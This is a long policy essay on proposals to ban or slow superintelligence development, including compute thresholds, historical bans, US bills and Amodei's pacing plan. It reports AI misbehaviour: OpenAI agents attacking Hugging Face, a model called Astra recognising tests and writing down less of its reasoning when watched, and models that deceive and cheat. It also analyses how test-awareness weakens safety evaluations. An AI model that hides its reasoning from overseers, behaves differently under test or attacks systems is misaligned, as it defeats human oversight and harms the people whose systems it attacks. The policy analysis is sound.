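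At the estimated rate of progress, a company could match today's 10²⁵-operation systems with a tenth of the computing in little more than two years, far below the level that triggers the American pause. In under five years, a training run small enough to need no approval under the draft treaty could match one that the treaty now forbids. Governments could lower the limits to keep up, but each reduction would subject more companies and universities to inspection, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. If the restrictions slowed progress so that the computing needed halved only every four years, the limits would stay useful for decades.

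A company can make an existing model more effective without further training by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies together, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A limit on training operations wouldn't prevent this, so a ban would also have to cover the use of chips to run existing models.

Regulators could use compute to decide which systems to examine and tests of ability to decide which to forbid. European law already uses compute in the first way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its maker extra duties. For superintelligence, testing would be the weak point, because a system could do harm while people were examining it.

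### What earlier bans had in their favour

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb, and a kilogram of plutonium is about as dangerous now as it was in 1970. A limit set in kilograms therefore needs little adjustment, while a limit on the computing operations used to train an AI needs adjusting every year.

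In "Paths Untaken" (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that societies have held back technologies more often than people remember, and that people forget partly because abandoned projects leave little trace. This is a useful correction to the belief that somebody always builds whatever is possible. But a count of successes can mislead if there was little demand for most of those technologies. Three cases show how much a ban's success depends on whether cheating is easy to detect and what cheats could gain from it.

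| Technology | Ease of detection | Military value | Commercial value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Low in the laboratory, high once someone tests a child's DNA | None | Small | No confirmed case |
| Biological weapons | Low | Uncertain | None | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Nuclear weapons | High for large plants and test explosions | Very high | None for bombs, large for power stations | Nine countries have them |
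| Superintelligence | High for large training runs, low for research | Possibly decisive | Very large | No agreement yet |

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. The Council of Europe adopted a protocol against cloning people the following year, and many countries passed laws against it. The United States never passed a federal ban, and scientists in China had cloned monkeys by 2018, yet there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a child. Almost nobody stood to gain from cloning people, because infertile couples have other options and cloned infants have no military use. The case is therefore weak evidence that a ban would hold for a technology worth trillions of dollars.

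The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Cheating was easy to hide because the equipment that grows germs for weapons can also make vaccines. Without inspections, the treaty restrained countries that had little interest in the weapons but failed to stop one that wanted them. AI research is similar, since the same computers and programmers can work on medicine or on superintelligence.

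Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging comparison, because their spread was limited even though countries wanted them badly. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and more than 60 years later the number is nine. Inspectors could look for large plants and particular materials, and countries that gave up the bomb received help with nuclear power and, in some cases, an ally's protection. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. If one extra country with superintelligence could dominate the rest, a few failures in half a century would be too many.

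None of the three bans took away a product that powerful companies were counting on. The Montreal Protocol did, and it worked partly because manufacturers could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals. Narrow AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares would allow, might be a partial substitute for superintelligence, since it could earn companies a great deal of money. But companies that have promised investors systems able to do nearly all human work would still be unable to deliver most of what those investors are paying for.

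### The bill's prospects and a narrower ban

When Sanders and Casar unveiled the Act, the Los Angeles Times reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January 2027. Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. They have said it should be a top priority for a Democratic majority, according to Common Dreams. But Trump, who has promised to encourage superintelligence, could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

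The sponsors also lack the support of some people who share their worries. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, agreed that Congress should act quickly to prevent irreversible harm, but thought they had overlooked other methods, such as independent bodies that check companies' safety practices. Two rival bills have sponsors from both parties. According to WLRN, the Frontier Act would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems.

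Casar now favours a smaller bill of his own. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and in an interview released on 11 November he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress. He thought some Republicans might support it. He wants the ban to last until people have better control of the situation, so it would be conditional, like the Statement's prohibition.

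When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed back to the larger Act. But Reason found that the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so a new bill would need a definition. If it copied the Act's wording about AI that can "automate or greatly accelerate" research, it would have the same problem with existing models.

A ban might work better if it forbade activities instead of abilities, because developers know what they are doing even when they can't predict what a system will be able to do. Congress could, for example, require a person to approve every experiment an AI system proposes and every change it makes to its successor. Chinese and Western scientists endorsed much the same principle at their Beijing meeting in 2024.

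Approval could easily become a formality, though. An engineer who had to approve 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. The law would need to limit how much work one person could approve, or require reviewers to show that they understood it, and either rule would slow companies that obeyed it, giving an advantage to those that didn't. Outsiders would also find cheating hard to spot. A company that broke a limit on training would need more chips and electricity, but one that quietly let its AI run the research might use the same building and machines as before. Inspectors would depend mainly on the company's own computer logs and on employees willing to report violations.

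## Slowing down as a third answer

Some people who want superintelligence, or think nobody can enforce a ban on it, still want it to arrive more slowly. They call this pacing, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when developers reach a specified level of capability. The idea gained support inside the companies during 2026. Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, as Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* The letter didn't specify when those tools should be used.

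In his response of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei said companies should slow down now. On 30 November he published a second part, outlining a law that would require them to.

### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

The first reason Amodei gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a failure he thought every company should treat as its own. He worried that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

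The attack could also be an argument for better security and closer monitoring, which don't require a company to slow down. Amodei's case for slowing depends on what companies would do with the extra time. He thinks the 2023 pause proposal made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failures directly. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would use the time to improve operations and to work on alignment, testing, and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model.

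He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

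Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so that day.

### How much progress fits into a year or two

Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. METR measures progress by asking how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours and found that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over t months, the length of task therefore grows by a factor of

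2^(t/3.6).

| Period | Doublings | Growth in task length over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (how long Anthropic now keeps a new model out of capabilities research) | 0.13 | 9 per cent |
| Six weeks (Anthropic's delay in training its next model) | 0.38 | 30 per cent |
| 90 days (the longest initial wait Amodei proposes for a law) | 0.8 | 77 per cent |
| One year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Two years | 6.7 | 100 times |

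At this pace, the best models would go from 27 hours to about 270 in a year, or nearly seven working weeks, and to about 2,700 in two years, well over a working year.

To gain time, companies would have to spread the same progress over a longer period. If the critical level is 12 months away at the present pace, gaining a year means reaching it in 24 months, so the doubling time would have to rise from 3.6 months to 7.2. That is close to the seven months METR measured for 2019 to early 2025, so Amodei would in effect be asking the industry to return to its recent speed. If the critical level is only six months away, gaining a year requires a doubling time of 10.8 months, and gaining two years requires 18 months.

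The critical level may be further off than METR's figure suggests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark exaggerates what AI can do in real work, which is messier than tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his argument. In October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. They therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks of a few hours, rather than 27. But the estimate for two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23 per cent in March, so AI was also improving quickly at real work.

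### Five principles for a law

Amodei outlined his proposed legislation in the second essay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Hot Air's hostile *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) list much the same five elements.

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
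2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, much as large banks admit supervisors.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to develop future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.
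5. A qualified agency would set thresholds of capability, and companies could pass each one only with safeguards to match.

Amodei prefers thresholds to caps on computing power but proposes no figures for them. He wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He argues that voluntary rules aren't enough because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

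### How the wait would work

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He is concerned about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor with no human involvement. He would let people keep using AI as a research assistant, which already has a large effect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI, so without AI's help the company would be improving its models roughly 1.2 times as fast as before instead of 1.9 times. METR considered its estimates very uncertain.

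The earlier example of explosive progress can show the effect of a waiting period. In that example, the first successor takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last. Suppose a new model can't be used for research until the waiting period ends, while older models continue the research. The table shows how many months after the start each successor would be ready.

| Successor | No wait | Wait of 14 days | Wait of 90 days |
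|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 18 | 18.3 | 19.5 |
| Third | 21 | 21.5 | 24 |
| Fourth | 22.5 | 23.3 | 27 |
| Fifth | 23.3 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| Sixth | 23.6 | 24.9 | 30 |

The 90-day wait delays the sixth successor by more than six months, while Anthropic's own 14-day rule delays it by little more than one month. Progress still speeds up under either rule, because the older models doing the research are also improving. The fifth successor also arrives before the fourth has finished its wait, so evaluators would have to study two unfamiliar models at once. A stricter rule could forbid a company to start training a successor until the previous wait had ended, which would keep successive models at least 90 days apart. Legislators would also have to define "significantly more capable", since a company could reach a large improvement through several small ones.

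### What the companies endorsed and what they did

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's first essay within days. Financial Express's *We must slow the pace* (2026) quotes Altman and Musk.

| Company | What its leader said in September | What it had done by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed pacing | Began working with embedded evaluators, delayed training its next model and put new frontier releases on hold |
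| OpenAI | Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" | Promised evaluators the same access, paused its most capable training and then released GPT-6 Astra |
| xAI | Musk said Amodei was "right" | Signed the White House Accord |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis expressed support | Google signed the Accord and released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks |

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei fears most, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

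Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January at the earliest. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Diario TI adds that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, but describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Sceptics joked that Anthropic had missed a deadline and called it restraint. Outsiders can't easily disprove that, which is one reason to want evaluators inside the company.

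OpenAI said its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". The pause lasted a few weeks, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Testers then found that OpenAI's model Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but the company released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition, because a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

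OpenAI's plan of 30 November would deal with this through shared standards. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI would rely on an agreement between companies, whereas Amodei now wants a law.

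He is unlikely to get one from the present administration, because Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the first essay appeared.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

An agreement between companies to slow down could break antitrust law. On 18 September, six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slowing AI. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks on safety, and Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

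The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival companies agreed to hold back better products, they would harm customers in much the same way as price fixing does. But plaintiffs have to show an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough, so approving posts on social media look like weak evidence of one. A signed set of thresholds, such as OpenAI proposes, would be much stronger evidence.

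The companies probably couldn't defend such a deal by pointing to its purpose. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on price competition among members before the Supreme Court, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous, and said that anyone who thought so should take the argument to Congress.

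Congress can allow exceptions. The Defense Production Act lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision, and officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A law like Amodei's would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same statute haven't made a deal with each other. But he wrote in September that passing laws is slow and AI is fast, so companies should set voluntary standards in parallel, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

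### Critics who think pacing is too weak

Members of Congress criticised the first essay on the day it appeared. Representative Ro Khanna of California said it "doesn't go nearly far enough" and called for a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, also of California, asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could turn off its models, now and in the future. After the second essay, Casar again called for a ban, and Sanders has said that people racing towards a cliff should brake rather than ease off the accelerator. Amodei would answer that developers can still steer, which is the point in dispute.

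Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) collects objections from specialists. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and the plan would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The 90-day column in the table above supports his view, at least if each model halves the time needed for the next. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Companies could then continue as before "with a stamp of approval".

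Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the second essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. A draft bill that the company had given to congressional offices leaked in October. By Bullock's account, it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. The second essay proposes nearly the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft left out things the company would ultimately like to see, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. Amodei has since promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing them into a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

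### Critics who see self-interest or a gift to rivals

Other critics think that pacing would suit Anthropic. The company had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air, a conservative site. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that big companies can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than newcomers can. It also notes that OpenAI, where Amodei was research director, withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of fake news and spam, and that no disaster followed when more capable models came out. GPT-2 couldn't hack anything, so the comparison tells us little about agents that have hacked systems. False alarms are still harmful, and Bostrom fears that a pause called too early would make people unwilling to accept a later one.

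In August, David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the notoriously slow American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting firms with low revenue or training spending. Anthropic's draft legislation fits that description badly. Hot Air published the complaint that the draft counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, when the real frontier is around 10²⁷. At the rental prices used earlier for hidden chips, a start-up could train a model with 10²⁵ operations for about $7 million.

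Some of the five principles would hurt Anthropic more than others would. The fixed costs of audits and evaluators fall hardest on small companies. A waiting period that applied to everyone would roughly preserve the companies' current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. Capability thresholds would stop the leading company first while its competitors caught up, so a company that cared only about its market position would be unlikely to propose them while it was ahead.

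Hot Air also objects that Chinese companies would ignore the rules. It points to 33 researchers, from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions, who published a road map to recursive self-improvement two days before the first essay. Amodei's own figures make this a serious problem. He puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most, yet hopes to gain a year or two by slowing down. If the United States slowed down by that much and China did not, China would overtake it before the extra time ran out. Amodei's plan therefore needs China to slow down too, whether through an agreement, because of tighter limits on chips, or because it no longer had newer American models to copy. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of the lead, and repeated waits would soon use up the rest.

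### Whether slowing down keeps the decision open

Pacing could leave a society freer to decide whether to build superintelligence. Amodei writes that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate, and a referendum, a treaty or an alignment method would need that time. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want governments to prepare now for slowing down without committing to it, by choosing measures that would do little harm if the fears proved overblown. Two of the five principles would go further and give officials the power to stop a company from training a model, which recent official texts do not.

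But pacing differs from waiting because the building continues. During an extra year, companies would sell more shares, open more data centres and sign up more customers, all of which would make a later refusal harder. The proposed power to refuse also covers only safety. Regulators would have no grounds to block a model that passed its tests and had the required safeguards, even if most citizens would rather keep running their own affairs than hand them to a machine. OpenAI comes closer to that objection when it writes that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In principle, society could decide not to build it at all.

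Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. Even if a treaty removed the first reason, he might still favour building. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Without an answer, nobody can tell how much of his opposition to a pause is about China. If pacing became law, officials could refuse particular models on safety grounds, which would leave the question of whether to build partly open, but Amodei's own pacing strategy is to build unless he stops believing that safe AI is possible.

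Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can, or of how he would notice if he were wrong. An obvious reason to stop would be if alignment methods kept working on one model and then failing on its successor. Another would be an attack like the one on Hugging Face by a model that had passed every test. But Amodei responded to the Hugging Face attack by proposing to slow down, and a company can treat almost any single failure as a reason to be more careful rather than to stop.

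Good test results may also be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes their test, and a dangerous one passes only if it recognises that it is being tested. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time, as Astra did, a pass lowers the estimated danger from 20 per cent to 11. If it recognises the test nine times in ten, a pass lowers the estimate only to 18 per cent. As models become better at spotting tests, developers could learn less from each pass.

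Embedded evaluators could judge more independently than Anthropic whether the time to stop had come, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic can still limit what they publish. Anthropic let METR see internal data and publish its main conclusions freely, but redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore could not check METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz adds that companies have not given evaluators the same full access as employees because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's promise would be easier to judge if it said before training its next model which results would make it stop, and then let METR announce whether they had occurred.
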